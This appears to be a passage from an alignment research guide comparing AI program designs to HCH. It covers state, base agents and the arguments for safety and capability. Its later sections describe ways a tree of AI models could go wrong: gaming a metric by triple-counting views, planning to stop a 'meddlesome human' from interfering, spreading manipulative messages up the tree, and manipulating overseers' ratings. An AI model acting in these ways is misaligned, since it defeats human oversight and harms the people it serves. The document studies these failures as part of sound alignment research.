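The ten-line `answer` program, with an ordinary language model at each node, meets neither the pointer criterion nor the bandwidth criterion. The strong HCH program meets the pointer criterion, but it fails the bandwidth criterion unless something limits the size of a node's notes. The arrangement with a privileged and a quarantined model partly meets the pointer criterion, because the privileged model can pass pointers on but can't open them. It partly meets the bandwidth criterion only if the quarantined model's readable replies have a restricted type.

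## State: what persists between calls

A node that passes on a pointer without opening it relies on the data behind it staying the same. Whether it does depends on the program's state, which is whatever one step leaves behind for later steps. Programmers use the word "state" for several different things, and the three reference structures don't treat them alike:

| Kind of state | Example from the flood wall | Weak HCH | Strong HCH | Meta-execution |
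|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working notes inside one node | The cost node's list of prices | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A consulted agent that remembers | The cost node answers a second question from the same list | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Shared data that nodes can change | A price table that every node may edit | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Effects on the outside world | An email to a builder | Only through the final reply | Only through the final reply | Only through the action that ends each round |

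All three structures allow working notes, because even the simplest node has to keep its question and the replies to its subcalls. A programming session whose variables last from step to step, as in recursive language models, also counts as working notes if only one node can change it.

In meta-execution, [red] leads to a different state in each round, which may also look like shared data. But the surrounding program makes that change between rounds, so every node that follows [red] during a round finds the same state.

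Effects on the outside world are the hardest to reverse. If a child makes a bad decision, a parent in strong HCH can return to an earlier version of that child, but this doesn't undo an email the child has already sent to accept a builder's quote.

### Why Christiano forbids overwriting

Christiano describes meta-execution as purely functional, a programming term for computing new values without changing old ones. If a node asks an agent to "sort the list [purple]", the agent might reply that the sorted list is [black], and [purple] will still point to the unsorted list. A new message can share parts with an old one. To correct the third chapter of a report, a node makes a new report whose third pointer points to the corrected chapter and whose other pointers point to the original chapters.

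He chose this design because he saw no general way to decide when a node *should* change shared data. Suppose the town's price table lists the wall at £4 million. One node notices that this leaves out 20 per cent tax and changes it to £4.8 million. Another node, which has learned that the table excludes tax, adds 20 per cent to the figure it finds and writes £5.76 million. Each change was sensible by itself, but the table now includes the tax twice.

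To avoid this, each node would have to know how the others use the table. Christiano calls such understandings contracts, and every program that overwrites data has its own. A tree consists of copies of one agent, so the agent would need to start with a contract that works for every task. If nodes never overwrite anything, they need only the rule "return a helpful answer", which people already roughly understand. The first node would reply "£4.8 million including tax", and its parent would decide what to do with the figure.

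Engineers do write contracts for particular jobs. Slack's *Managing context in long run agentic applications* describes a journal for security investigations with six types of entry: decisions, observations, findings, questions, actions and hypotheses. Each entry also records the phase, round and time. An agent that finds "credential stuffing" listed under hypotheses has a reason not to treat it as a fact. The designers could choose these types because they knew what the agents would be investigating. The designer of a tree that has to answer any question doesn't know what it will be asked, which is why Christiano wanted a single universal contract. He didn't claim to have proved that functional programming is the only option, and said he would be curious to hear of a comparably natural alternative.

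### Asking an agent without changing it

The same rule applies to agents, so a question to agent A produces a new version, A′, and leaves A available:

    send to A:  "What would a wall cost?"           → "£4 million", A′
    send to A:  "What would an upstream dam cost?"  → "£9 million", A″
    send to A′: "What would an upstream dam cost?"  → "£7 million", A‴

The agent that answers the second question has no record of the wall. The agent that answers the third has just priced one, and it gives a lower estimate for the dam, perhaps because the smaller figure is in its notes. The parent can choose whether to ask an agent with or without that history. An ordinary chat thread has only one current version of the agent, and every question changes it, so the second question always goes to an agent that has already answered the first.

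### The order test

This difference suggests a test for shared state. Call two subcalls independent if neither message depends on the other's reply. Run them in one order many times, then in the other order. If r₁ and r₂ are the two replies and a is the parent's final answer, the distribution should be the same:

    P(r₁, r₂, a | first, then second) = P(r₁, r₂, a | second, then first)

The tester also has to give each child the same allowance in both orders, because under Ought's budget rule any calls one child leaves unused become available to the next. The parent's notes should also list the replies in the same order, since a language model may respond differently to the same facts in a different sequence.

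**A shared variable** makes the program fail if one child changes it and another reads it. Suppose a variable holds the interest rate for comparing future costs with present ones. It starts at 4 per cent, and the child pricing the wall changes it to 5. Another child, valuing dam upkeep of £100,000 a year forever, gets £2.5 million (100,000 ÷ 0.04) if it runs first and £2 million if it runs second. The program would pass if the parent put the rate in each child's message. It can also pass with a shared variable if the children only add their costs to a running total and nothing reads the total until they have all finished, because the sum is the same in any order.

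**A shared file** can make the final answer depend on the order in which the children run, even if neither child reads the file and their replies stay the same. If both children save their findings under the same name, the parent sees only what the second child wrote. Separate files solve this, and the parent can then combine them. Coding agents that work on the same repository often need a similar separation.

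**A live web page** is harder to judge because it can change even when nothing in the tree changes it. A page of river levels, for example, might update between the two calls. Ought thinks it is probably acceptable to treat a lookup on Google or Wikipedia as an ordinary function if the information changes slowly compared with the time the problem takes to solve. If a page changes faster, the program can save a copy before either child starts, for both to read. If the difference between the two orders then disappears, the page caused it. Saving a copy isn't enough if a child can act through the page, for instance by booking a surveyor's last free appointment.

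A program can pass the order test and still let one child influence another. Suppose two children receive the same question, and whichever runs second copies the first one's answer from a shared file. The distribution of answers is the same in both orders, but the two answers always agree, so the parent may count one estimate as two. The caching that Ought suggests for saving work has this effect if the program reuses a saved reply whenever a question recurs. Caching removes the benefit of asking a language model twice when its replies vary, though it changes nothing if the base agent always gives the same reply to the same question. As with context isolation, only the program's design can establish that the children don't affect each other.

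The test also has nothing to compare when every call depends on the one before. *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* (2026) describes Engram, a system in which agents work one after another on problems such as copying a large dataset from one cloud region to many others. Each agent starts with a fresh context, reads a digest of earlier findings, fetches what it needs from an archive, runs its experiments and writes a summary back to the digest. The system would work the same way if each agent instead received one version of the digest and returned the next, with nothing overwritten. Long-lasting memory therefore doesn't require shared data that nodes can change.

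### Edits and persistent workspaces

Ought considered several ways to relax these restrictions. The mildest is to let H edit her own working notes, which Ought calls a workspace. Instead of adding each reply at the end, she can store it in a named register, such as A, where it replaces whatever was there.

Edits keep a workspace short enough to read, but they cause problems when several workers replace one person. Someone who overwrites register A may remember what it contained, but a new worker who takes over sees only the latest version. Ought suggests giving each worker 15 minutes to make a single change, instead of having one person take a series of actions in that time. Edits to private notes pass the order test because they don't affect other nodes, but subcalls that run at the same time and write to the same register can fail it.

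A more ambitious extension keeps every workspace open after it sends a reply. Ought's reason is that in ordinary recursion one bad reply can spoil the whole answer, and nobody can improve the work behind a reply after a node sends it. With persistent workspaces, workers can start from an empty answer and improve it gradually. Suppose the cost node has replied "£4 million" and a later worker adds the missing tax. The program copies the new figure into the parent's workspace and marks that workspace as stale, meaning someone needs to look at it again. If a worker rewords a question instead, the program marks the child's workspace as stale.

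Ought names three problems with this:

- Something has to choose which workspace a worker edits next. H can't choose, because she sees only one workspace. Looping over all of them may be good enough in theory, but it could be very inefficient.
- Budgets no longer have an obvious meaning. Ought's best guess is to give each child a small share and increase it later, with every increase marking the child as stale.
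- More calls mean more chances of a mistake. Repeated improvement seems related to correcting mistakes, but Ought had not worked out how.

The tree may also never settle. A parent might reword its question after reading a reply, which makes the child stale, and the child's new reply makes the parent stale again. If the tree does settle, its answers might depend on which workspace the program visits first. Keeping the old versions doesn't fix this, because nodes still need a label for the latest version, and that label is shared data that changes.

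### Pointers that nobody can copy

A conversation with the mayor needs a different solution because nobody can undo the effect of a question on her. Ought's first idea is a resource pointer, written &1, which no node can copy. A node that sends a message through &1 uses it up and receives &2 along with the reply. If the node hands &2 to a child, it no longer has &2 itself.

Two children therefore can't question the mayor at the same time, so they can't interfere with each other. If the order of their questions matters, the parent has to set it explicitly by choosing which child gets the pointer first. However, work that needs the mayor can't run in parallel. A parent that lends out its pointer also can't reach the mayor again unless the child returns a new one.

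Alternatively, the program can keep the conversation outside the tree. The top node receives a pointer to everything the mayor has said so far, and the tree returns one message for her. When she answers, the program adds her answer to the record and runs the whole tree again. Nothing changes during a run, but a tree of 100 calls that needs ten exchanges with the mayor takes 1,000 calls. Ought hoped to reduce this by reusing the parts of the tree that don't depend on her latest answer, which again requires persistent workspaces and a way to choose what to update.

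### Harth's objection to agents that remember

Rafael Harth objected to the kind of state that strong HCH does allow. His concern is with training, where earlier rounds may have made the model H works with more capable than she is. X₁ is a model that imitates H alone, X₂ is one that imitates H with access to X₁, and so on. Harth's explainer, *A guide to iterated amplification and debate*, describes a case in which X₈ can answer "super hard" questions and H receives a "super-duper hard" one. She has to split it into questions that are at most super hard, put these to X₈, and work out the answer from its replies.

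If X₈ remembers the conversation, H may not need to split the question. She can give X₈ the whole question, then repeatedly ask it to continue and check its work until it finishes. Harth concluded that it is then unclear why the process needs a human. Only H's own decomposition happens explicitly during training, since the lower levels exist only as behaviour that the model imitates. If she stops decomposing questions, the whole scheme no longer involves decomposition, and one model with plenty of time to think oversees the next. Harth allowed that this might also work, but he saw the purpose of decomposition as alignment rather than capability.

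In weak HCH, H gains nothing by passing on her whole question, but this strategy can work if the model remembers her earlier messages. Suppose one reply from X₁ is equivalent to 15 minutes of H's thinking, and at every stage H sends ten messages to the same copy of the model. If each model imitates perfectly, one reply from X₂ is equivalent to 150 minutes of H's thinking, and each later stage multiplies this by ten. One reply from X₆ is then equivalent to 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

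Under perfect imitation the human doesn't quite disappear, because the result is still H's reasoning, continued for a very long time. But the program iterates instead of decomposing, so nobody has had to split the problem into separate questions that a person could check in 15 minutes, and a mistake in the early notes can affect everything that follows. Harth's objection therefore seems right about the safety argument. It doesn't show that such a program lacks the structure of strong HCH, which allows nodes to decompose their questions but doesn't require it.

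Harth suggested telling H not to do this, but added that if she needs such an instruction, strong HCH trades some security for capability and isn't a straightforward improvement. A limit that the program enforces would be more reliable. For example, a single time allowance could cover all of an agent's messages instead of restarting with each one. The buyer with the sixty-page contract could still ask her one follow-up, but nobody could keep a single agent thinking for years.

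Meta-execution partly solves this problem by using fresh nodes to work out each action of an agent with memory, so a long conversation doesn't require any one node to think for long. But those nodes can have persistent helpers of their own, so the same problem can recur one level down.

Christiano discussed a related danger in a version of the training scheme where the model being trained also helps H judge it. The model could manipulate her judgments so that they reward further manipulation. He proposed that H sometimes avoid relying on the model, or that the scheme sometimes use an older version of it. Either measure would make H less dependent on one assistant but would not make her decompose the question.

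Harth later doubted that memory would help trees of ordinary people much. He thought it would help with a helper's lack of context, but not with the limit on how many times each person can switch between asking questions and thinking about the answers. He gave an 85 per cent chance that the researchers then testing such trees would not get one to do something like solve the hardest exercise in a textbook, if everyone was new to the material and had at most 30 minutes. This is compatible with his objection, because nobody limited to 30 minutes can become the tireless assistant it describes.

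### Grading state

An agent that remembers only moves the comparison from weak HCH to strong HCH. Shared data that nodes can overwrite counts against the program under all three structures, so changing the comparison doesn't help. It costs the program its grade for state, but the program can still meet the other four criteria. The grades are:

- **Met:** no node can change what another node has written or will read, and no node can act on the outside world before the final reply. For weak HCH, each node must also end when it replies. For strong HCH, other nodes must be able to consult it again in any of its earlier versions. The `answer` program meets the first standard and the `send` program meets the second.
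- **Partly met:** the program keeps nodes from affecting each other only by instruction, as when it tells each child to write in its own folder but doesn't stop it from writing elsewhere. A program compared with strong HCH also gets this grade if nodes can continue a conversation but can't return to an earlier version of it.
- **Not met:** nodes normally work by changing data that other nodes read, or by acting on the outside world while the tree is still running. Persistent workspaces belong here, even though they might correct mistakes that an ordinary HCH tree would leave in place.

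## Who answers at each node: human or model

A designer could replace every person in a tree with a language model without changing the rules about calls, messages or memory. But HCH also requires the machine to answer as H would.

The phrase "base case" can obscure who answers at each node, because it may mean either the base agent or the leaf call that ends a branch. In the ten-line `answer` program, the base agent is whatever `model` stands for, and a leaf call is any call that returns without asking a subquestion. Designers can change either one without changing the other. In the algorithmic experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the program that stood in for H could ask "primitive questions", such as where a permutation sends one element, and receive the correct answers directly from the data, without consulting the model X.

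A tree can also have people only at the leaves. Suppose a model splits up the flood-wall question and sends the smallest pieces to people, such as a surveyor who measures the height of the east bank. The tree still extends the model's judgment, because the model decides what to ask and how to weigh money against safety. Christiano and colleagues note that the way the human combines the subanswers implicitly defines what makes an answer good, and that combining them usually takes value judgments as well as facts. The base agent is therefore whoever splits the questions and combines the subanswers.

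### Four base agents

When a human answers at every node, the tree extends the judgment she can exercise in the time allowed. Nobody can build HCH this way, so Christiano also defined versions in which an algorithm replaces her.

One of them, HCHᴾ, uses a prediction algorithm P. Its output is P's prediction of what the human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Christiano calls this "totally different" from P's prediction of HCH:

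    HCHᴾ(q)                  = P's prediction of H(q, HCHᴾ)
    P's prediction of HCH(q) = P's prediction of H(q, HCH)

Suppose the question is whether the town should build its wall. In HCHᴾ, P predicts what H would do first, which might be to ask how likely a flood is. Another run of P receives that question and predicts what H would do with it, and the first run uses the reply to help predict H's next step. Each prediction is about how H would react to a few messages, so a tester can check it by showing her the same messages and seeing what she does. Predicting HCH directly means making a single guess at the final answer of an enormous tree, which nobody can run to check the guess.

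Christiano expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general, though it is easier to implement. One likely reason is that small errors about H can spread up the tree, whereas a direct prediction could draw on anything P knows, including facts H doesn't know.

In max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement learning algorithm A produces whatever reply will get the best evaluation from a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ. The human no longer writes replies. If A recommends the wall, she can ask other runs of A whether the cost estimate is sound before she scores the recommendation. She judges replies by her own standards, but A comes up with them and may find ones that she rates highly for bad reasons. Christiano and colleagues describe this danger for rewards in general, warning that a system trained to maximise users' ratings might manipulate the users.

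Neither version can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ can probably match its learning algorithm, while HCHᴾ probably can't match its predictor. If so, staying close to what a person would say reduces capability.

Today the base agent is usually a general assistant model. Its developers train it first to predict text by a huge number of authors, then on examples, ratings and tasks with checkable answers. The first stage resembles HCHᴾ and the second resembles max-HCHᴬ, but no single H's replies or scores define the target. The raters also may have rated without consulting a tree.

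| Base agent | Whose judgment the tree extends | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A human | Her own | A record of what she read, asked and replied at each node |
| A model that predicts one human (HCHᴾ) | That person's, as far as the predictions are right | Her own subquestions and replies when she gets the same messages |
| A model rewarded for one human's approval (max-HCHᴬ) | Her standards, applied to the model's ideas | Scores that she still stands by after more time and independent advice |
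| A general assistant | A mixture of its authors', raters' and developers' | Agreement with a person or group that someone named beforehand |

### What "human" can mean

Even a tree made entirely of people may not extend their judgment. William Saunders, who distinguished high-bandwidth from low-bandwidth overseers, describes three kinds of human node.

The first is Bob, a worker hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Bob reads a question of reasonable length, thinks briefly, and asks subquestions or replies as he sees fit. The case for trusting this tree is that Bob means well and reasons like a human, and that other people can monitor the messages because they are in ordinary language.

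The "human" at each node can also be a lookup table. A safety research team could write down 100 million possible queries and, for each one, the subquestions to ask and some simple code that combines the answers. If the tree is safe, it's because the team chose good rules and tested them.

The overseer's manual is an intermediate case. Alice's team writes instructions for splitting questions, and Bob studies and applies them while the team monitors his work. Saunders compares Bob to a translator. Nobody could list the German for every ten-word English sentence, but people can learn to translate any of them. Bob does the work himself, but mainly as a compressed form of a lookup table too large to write out.

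Saunders thinks the free-reasoning Bob gives an incomplete picture of why HCH might be safe. A large tree of such workers could hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident, and nobody would have planned against it. A commenter replied that using the table or the manual loses part of what had attracted people to the approach, which was that the system learns to reason in ways humans endorse and doesn't need researchers to foresee every problem. Saunders largely agreed about the table, but said that people using the manual can still correct some things themselves, such as a typo in a question, though low bandwidth limits how much they can notice.

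Most language-model programs also have something like a manual, because the developer gives the model standing instructions on how to split a task and what to report. Such a program may extend the developer's judgment on the points those instructions cover and the model's own judgment on everything else.

### Whether human judgment is worth extending

Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of Christiano's approach, asked how future historians might explain HCH's success as a target for AI, given how unreliable human reasoning seems. He said, for example, that most professional decision theorists apparently favour a theory he regards as mistaken, and that almost everyone is overconfident about morality and other subjects that matter for alignment. Adding more copies of H doesn't remove an error that every copy would make.

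One possible answer is that an alignment plan need not rely on HCH being good. Christiano said this about a plan Jan Leike was pursuing at OpenAI, in the same discussion, parts of which appear in *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*. Leike's plan also splits up tasks, but its safety depends on whether teams of weak agents can compete with strong ones. As Leike understood it, the question is whether a smart system could get malicious code past a motivated human who has an equally smart assistant. Not relying on HCH may be a good reason to prefer Leike's plan, but it doesn't defend HCH.

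Saunders's exchange with the commenter suggests the more direct answer of building checks into the process. Alice's team could add a thousand questions solely to flag faulty reasoning. These should help with mistakes the team can anticipate, but they would help less with a moral view that everyone on the team holds too confidently.

Wei Dai's doubt counts most against HCH as a definition of enlightened judgment. It is a weaker reason to prefer a tree of assistant models to HCH, because those models learned from human writing and human ratings and may have picked up many of the same errors.

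### Strong models above, cheaper models below

Many programs use an expensive model at the top and cheaper ones for the subcalls. If S is the strong model and W the cheap one, such a program computes

    S(q, HCH_W)

where HCH_W is a tree with W at every node. Everything below the top can be a perfectly good HCH, but of W. The definition breaks at the top, because S isn't consulting something that answers as S would.

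The trees used in training are also mixed. In amplification, the human at the top consults the model X, but the difference between them shrinks as X learns to imitate her. In a product that keeps the same cheap model below the top node, the difference between the top and the lower nodes remains.

Weaker children can make an answer much less reliable because one good answer may need several good subanswers. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this. On problems that needed one more level of recursion, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than X was on the level below, since it needed X to get several answers right. If S needs five correct replies and W gives each with probability 0.9, all five are right 59 per cent of the time. Using copies of S that are each right 98 per cent of the time raises this to 90 per cent. Both figures assume that errors are independent and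 that S can't spot them.

Using the weak model W does no harm on questions where the strong model S would give the same answer, such as finding a date on a page. A mixed tree could therefore behave like an HCH of S if it sent W only these questions. Someone would have to show that W gets only such questions, because the tree's structure doesn't ensure it.

### Three early experiments

In the first experiment, by Christiano and colleagues in 2018, a hand-written algorithm filled the role of H. To find where a permutation sends an element after ten steps, for example, the algorithm asked where the element goes after five steps, then where that result goes after five more. A second model learned to predict the algorithm's decisions, so this was in effect HCHᴾ with an algorithm in place of the human.

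The number of calls to H ranged from 6,000 for evaluating expressions to 24,000 for finding shortest paths. Training a model directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Learning how H splits a question therefore took far fewer examples than learning the whole task, which matters if H is a person with limited time. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples, and the reduction depends on whether H can split the task.

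In Ought's experiments with its apps Mosaic and Relay, people did all the thinking, with no automation. In a later experiment, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The claim passed only if every step passed.

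Ought analysed 49 of these trees using 2,722 judgments. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, and the best settings for combining judgments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and with another reasonable choice, only 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true.

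The settings mattered so much because judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely, so "a human" doesn't fully describe a base agent. The judges also leaned towards believing claims, and on most steps their average estimate was above 50 per cent even when the claim was false. This gives Wei Dai's worry some support, though the experiment wasn't a full HCH. Its judges were different people, they couldn't ask their own questions, and experts who had read the whole review chose the steps.

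Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, then put a trained language model at the nodes. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they fine-tuned GPT-3 to summarise novels far too long for it to read at once. A fixed algorithm cut the book into sections. The model summarised each section, then batches of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Three levels of recursion were enough for books of hundreds of thousands of words.

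The model first learned to imitate summaries that people had written. People then compared pairs of its summaries, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and the summariser learned to produce summaries that scored highly on the second model. To judge a summary high in the tree, people read the summaries below it instead of the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that each comparison or example would have cost over 50 times as much if people had needed to read the book. The final summaries matched the quality of human ones for about 5 per cent of books, and they often left out important details.

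This is the closest of the three to max-HCHᴬ, since people judged the replies with help from the model's own work lower in the tree. The people were a pool of paid labelers, so the tree extended their shared standards for a summary. It also departed from HCH because the model couldn't choose its subquestions and each node saw earlier summaries from its own level, which breaks context isolation.

Wu and colleagues also provide a little evidence about trees that mix models. They usually used one model for the whole tree, but at times their best model for summarizing sections was trained on preferences, while their best model for the next level was trained only by imitation. Early on, they trained separate models for the two levels, then found that a single model for all levels worked better. But that model was trained on summaries written by earlier versions, so when it called itself, its own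 summaries were unfamiliar input. This problem got worse higher in the tree.

### How closely models reproduce one person

HCHᴾ needs a model that predicts a particular person. Researchers have recently measured how well language models do this, mostly with questionnaires.

The most encouraging figure comes from a study by Park and colleagues, described in *Identity from the Outside* (2026). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The simulations reproduced people's answers to a national social survey with 85 per cent accuracy, against about 70 per cent for simulations given only demographic facts. These percentages are relative to how well people reproduce their own answers two weeks later. If a person repeats 80 per cent of her answers, a simulation that matches 68 per cent of her original answers scores 85 per cent. The supplementary analyses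 in Park and colleagues' paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), now cover Claude Opus 5.5 as well as the older GPT-4o.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, obtained much weaker results on new questions. They gave a model each person's answers to over 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on both the people and these "digital twins". Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

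| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

High scores in the accuracy column can be misleading, because a model given no information about the person did almost as well. The correlations show whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across one person's answers to different questions. A simulation can do well on that measure by predicting which statements nearly everyone agrees with. For HCHᴾ, the comparison between people matters more, because it tests whether the simulation distinguishes H from everybody else.

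A node in HCH must also change its mind in the way H would when a reply comes back. Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *HugAgent*, tested something close to this. They interviewed people about healthcare, surveillance or zoning and kept data from 54 of them. Models then had to predict what each person believed and how new information would change their opinions and reasons. Thirteen people repeated the tasks two weeks later, which gives a human ceiling. For GPT-4o, the results were:

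| What the predictor had | Current beliefs (% correct) | Beliefs after new information (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own memory, two weeks later | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| The person's interview on the same topic | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| The person's interview on a different topic | 58.6 | 44.6 |
| Only the person's demographic background | 58.5 | 39.8 |

When given another person's interview on the same topic, GPT-4o scored 39.3 per cent on changed beliefs, so it had been using information about the individual. But hardly any of that information carried over to a new topic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on changed beliefs, at 68.6 per cent, still 17 points below the ceiling. Most of the models' errors were predictions of no change. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49 per cent of the time about whether a belief had changed, though when it was, it usually got the direction right too. A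 base agent with this tendency might ask sensible subquestions and then give the replies too little weight.

The models that Li and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. All three projects measure opinions, choices and short tasks. None tests whether a model would split a hard question the way one particular person would, though splitting questions is most of what H does.

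### The substitution test

A tester can measure that directly by putting the human in the model's place. At some node in a real run, the model has notes n, which contain its message and any replies so far. The human gets the same notes, the same time and the same right to make subcalls. For each possible next step x, whether a subquestion or a reply, the test asks that

    P(x | model, n) = P(x | H, n)

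A practical version would work like this:

1. Name the person and fix her time per node before the run.
2. Pick nodes from every level. In a tree of 1,111 nodes, a random sample would rarely include the top one, whose choices affect all the others.
3. Give her the notes from each chosen node without showing her what the model did.
4. Continue the run once with her step and once with the model's, and compare the final answers. Two differently worded questions may lead to the same place.
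5. Repeat some nodes with her two weeks later, and give the same nodes to another sensible person.

The model's rate of agreement with H is meaningful only when compared with the two rates measured in the last step. Suppose H agrees with herself 80 per cent of the time, the other person agrees with her 73 per cent of the time, and the model 72 per cent. The model is a fair stand-in for a sensible person, but there's no evidence that it stands in for H in particular. For max-HCHᴬ, the tester should instead compare the scores H gives with those she gives after longer thought, since A's replies are supposed to differ from hers.

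Some programs can be ruled out as approximations of HCH without comparing the model's replies to H's. If a node's notes run to 75,000 words, a person who reads 250 words a minute needs five hours to read them. If H has only 15 minutes per node, a model that uses all the notes is doing something H couldn't. The designer can allow H a day per node instead, but that specifies a different HCH.

A model can also fail to approximate H by being better than her. If it detects a flaw in the engineers' report that she would have missed, the town gets better advice, but the tree no longer extends her judgment. A model can pass on every sampled node yet differ from H on a rare input, so a pass supports the inductive argument for HCH's safety only on the kinds of input that the tester tried.

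The grades for who answers depend on both the identity of the base agent and whether it is the same throughout:

- **Met:** one specified person answers at every node, or one model does and has passed the substitution test against that person on the kind of task in question.
- **Partly met:** the same model answers everywhere, but nobody has shown that it replies as a specified person would. The `answer` program with a general assistant belongs here, as do Ought's question trees, where different people stood in for one H.
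- **Not met:** the nodes use base agents that would respond differently to the same notes, as when a strong model delegates to a cheaper one on questions where their replies differ.

Someone who treats HCH purely as a model of computation need not compare the language model with a person. On that reading, a tree meets the criterion if the same model answers at every node, but a mixed tree still fails.

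## Which features support safety and which support capability

Designers usually want a program to resemble HCH either because a tree may be more capable than any of its nodes or because it may be as safe as they are. The argument for each benefit depends on different features of the tree.

### The two arguments

The capability argument has two premises:

- **Splitting:** nodes can break a hard question into parts, and those parts into smaller ones, until each is small enough for one node to answer.
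- **Scaling:** nodes can combine the replies well enough that a tree with more nodes gives better answers.

The safety argument has three:

- **Base:** the agent at every node is trying to help.
- **Aggregation:** a tree of agents that are trying to help is also trying to help.
- **Distillation:** a fast model trained to copy the tree is still trying to help.

If the safety premises are true, the conclusion holds at every round of training. The first agent is trying to help, so its tree is too, and so is the fast copy of that tree. The copy then becomes the base agent of the next tree. A program that answers questions without training a successor needs only the first two premises, which cover the first agent and its tree.

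In 2017, Christiano called this induction plausible and said nobody had formalised it. He gave a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train safe, state-of-the-art agents of one common type.

### What fails without each feature

A natural guess is that recursion and pointers mostly serve capability, that the base agent, bounded inputs and readable messages mostly serve safety, and that isolation serves both. One can test this by removing each feature in turn and checking which premise becomes weaker. Message passing and state each cover more than one property, so the table lists those properties separately.

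| What the designer removes | Capability premise that suffers | Safety premise that suffers | Mostly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | Splitting | Distillation | Capability |
| Context isolation | Splitting, if the parent's notes are very long | Aggregation | Safety |
| Pointers | Splitting, if the data are very long | None directly | Capability |
| Limits on what a node reads | None | Base | Safety |
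| Messages that people can read | None | Aggregation and distillation | Safety |
| Agents that remember | Scaling, slightly | None | Capability |
| The ban on overwriting | Scaling | Aggregation | Both |
| The trusted base agent | None, if its replacement is as able | Base | Safety |

Without **recursion**, only a single layer of helpers remains, and the program fails on the flood-wall question as soon as one of its parts needs splitting again. This doesn't make a program that only answers questions less safe, because a shallow tree is no more likely to pursue harmful goals than a deep one. But removing recursion can make training less safe. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes a scheme in which each new model is stronger than its predecessor but much weaker than the tree of predecessors that trains it, so the tree can recognise a harmful plan. The tree checks answers thoroughly only now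 and then, because this takes a lot of work, and punishes deception harshly. If it checks one answer in a hundred and always catches deception in the answers it checks, the penalty has to exceed 99 times what the model gains from a successful deception. Without recursion, the checkers may be too weak to catch anything.

**Isolation** supports safety more clearly than capability. An isolated child can't tailor its reply to its parent's purpose, though it also can't object to a purpose it hasn't been shown. Isolation helps capability only when the parent's notes are so long that reading them would waste the child's time. Sharing shorter notes often helps.

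None of the safety premises mentions pointers, but if there are limits on what each node can read, a tree needs pointers for tasks like sorting a million readings. Lifting those limits makes the nodes more capable but weakens the base premise, because it lets in the long, manipulative inputs that security amplification is meant to keep out.

**Readable messages** let people find where an unintended error entered the tree, and they give the checkers used in training more to check. The answers might even improve if the nodes instead exchanged lists of numbers that only models could interpret.

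**Memory** saves a parent from repeating itself, but a tree can work without it and, given Harth's objection, may be safer without it. The **ban on overwriting** matters more. When two nodes both corrected the price table for tax, the town got a wrong figure, even though each correction was meant to help.

If an equally able stranger replaces the **base agent**, the capability argument still holds but the safety argument fails, because aggregation and distillation can only preserve good intentions that already exist. Perfect recursion, isolation and messages would make a malicious agent more capable without making it safer.

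### Aligned parts and an unaligned whole

Even if the agent at every node is trustworthy, the system as a whole may not be. Christiano conceded this in an exchange with Wei Dai: "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." He hoped to show that amplification preserves alignment, but said the argument wasn't trivial.

In an example from *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing views as a step towards this, and another group works on increasing views without understanding how they relate to revenue. If the second group finds that it can count every view three times, it does its own task very well but does nothing to increase revenue.

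A tree can also pursue a goal more ruthlessly than any of its members would. Suppose a node asks what to do if the user's values are V. Its children can work backwards, asking what would bring V about, then what would bring that about. Christiano imagined such a chain leading to a step that ensures "this meddlesome human" can't interfere. He expects a careful node to notice that this step is bad. In an isolated tree, though, the node may see only "How can we prevent interruptions?", which looks like an ordinary question about reliability.

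John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who is critical of HCH, describes how a message could take over a tree without anyone planning it. A node far down ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, and argues for this. Its parent passes the message on if the argument is convincing, and each node above does the same. If one reply in a million is like this, the tree with 1,111,111,111 nodes produces about 1,100 of them. The ones that get to the top are the most persuasive, whether or not they are true. Another commenter added that the most durable messages would be those that people tend to restore when a copy comes out slightly wrong. Such messages would probably be hard to spot because they would resemble exaggerated versions of ordinary human concerns.

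Christiano's main response is to require more of the base agent than good intentions. The *FAQ* accepts that if well-meaning assistants keep delegating to other assistants, the hundredth may have a badly distorted idea of what the user wants. Christiano therefore wants to preserve alignment together with extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough, a combination he calls corrigibility. Such an agent asks its supervisor whenever it is unsure what she would approve of, so the agents working on views would ask before counting each one three times. Christiano's intuition is that agents with some of this caution want more of it, in which case distortions would shrink as work passes down the tree. He agrees that this may be wrong and that he would then be far more pessimistic. Caution still leaves a gap, because an agent asks for guidance only when something strikes it as doubtful,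 and the question about interruptions might not.

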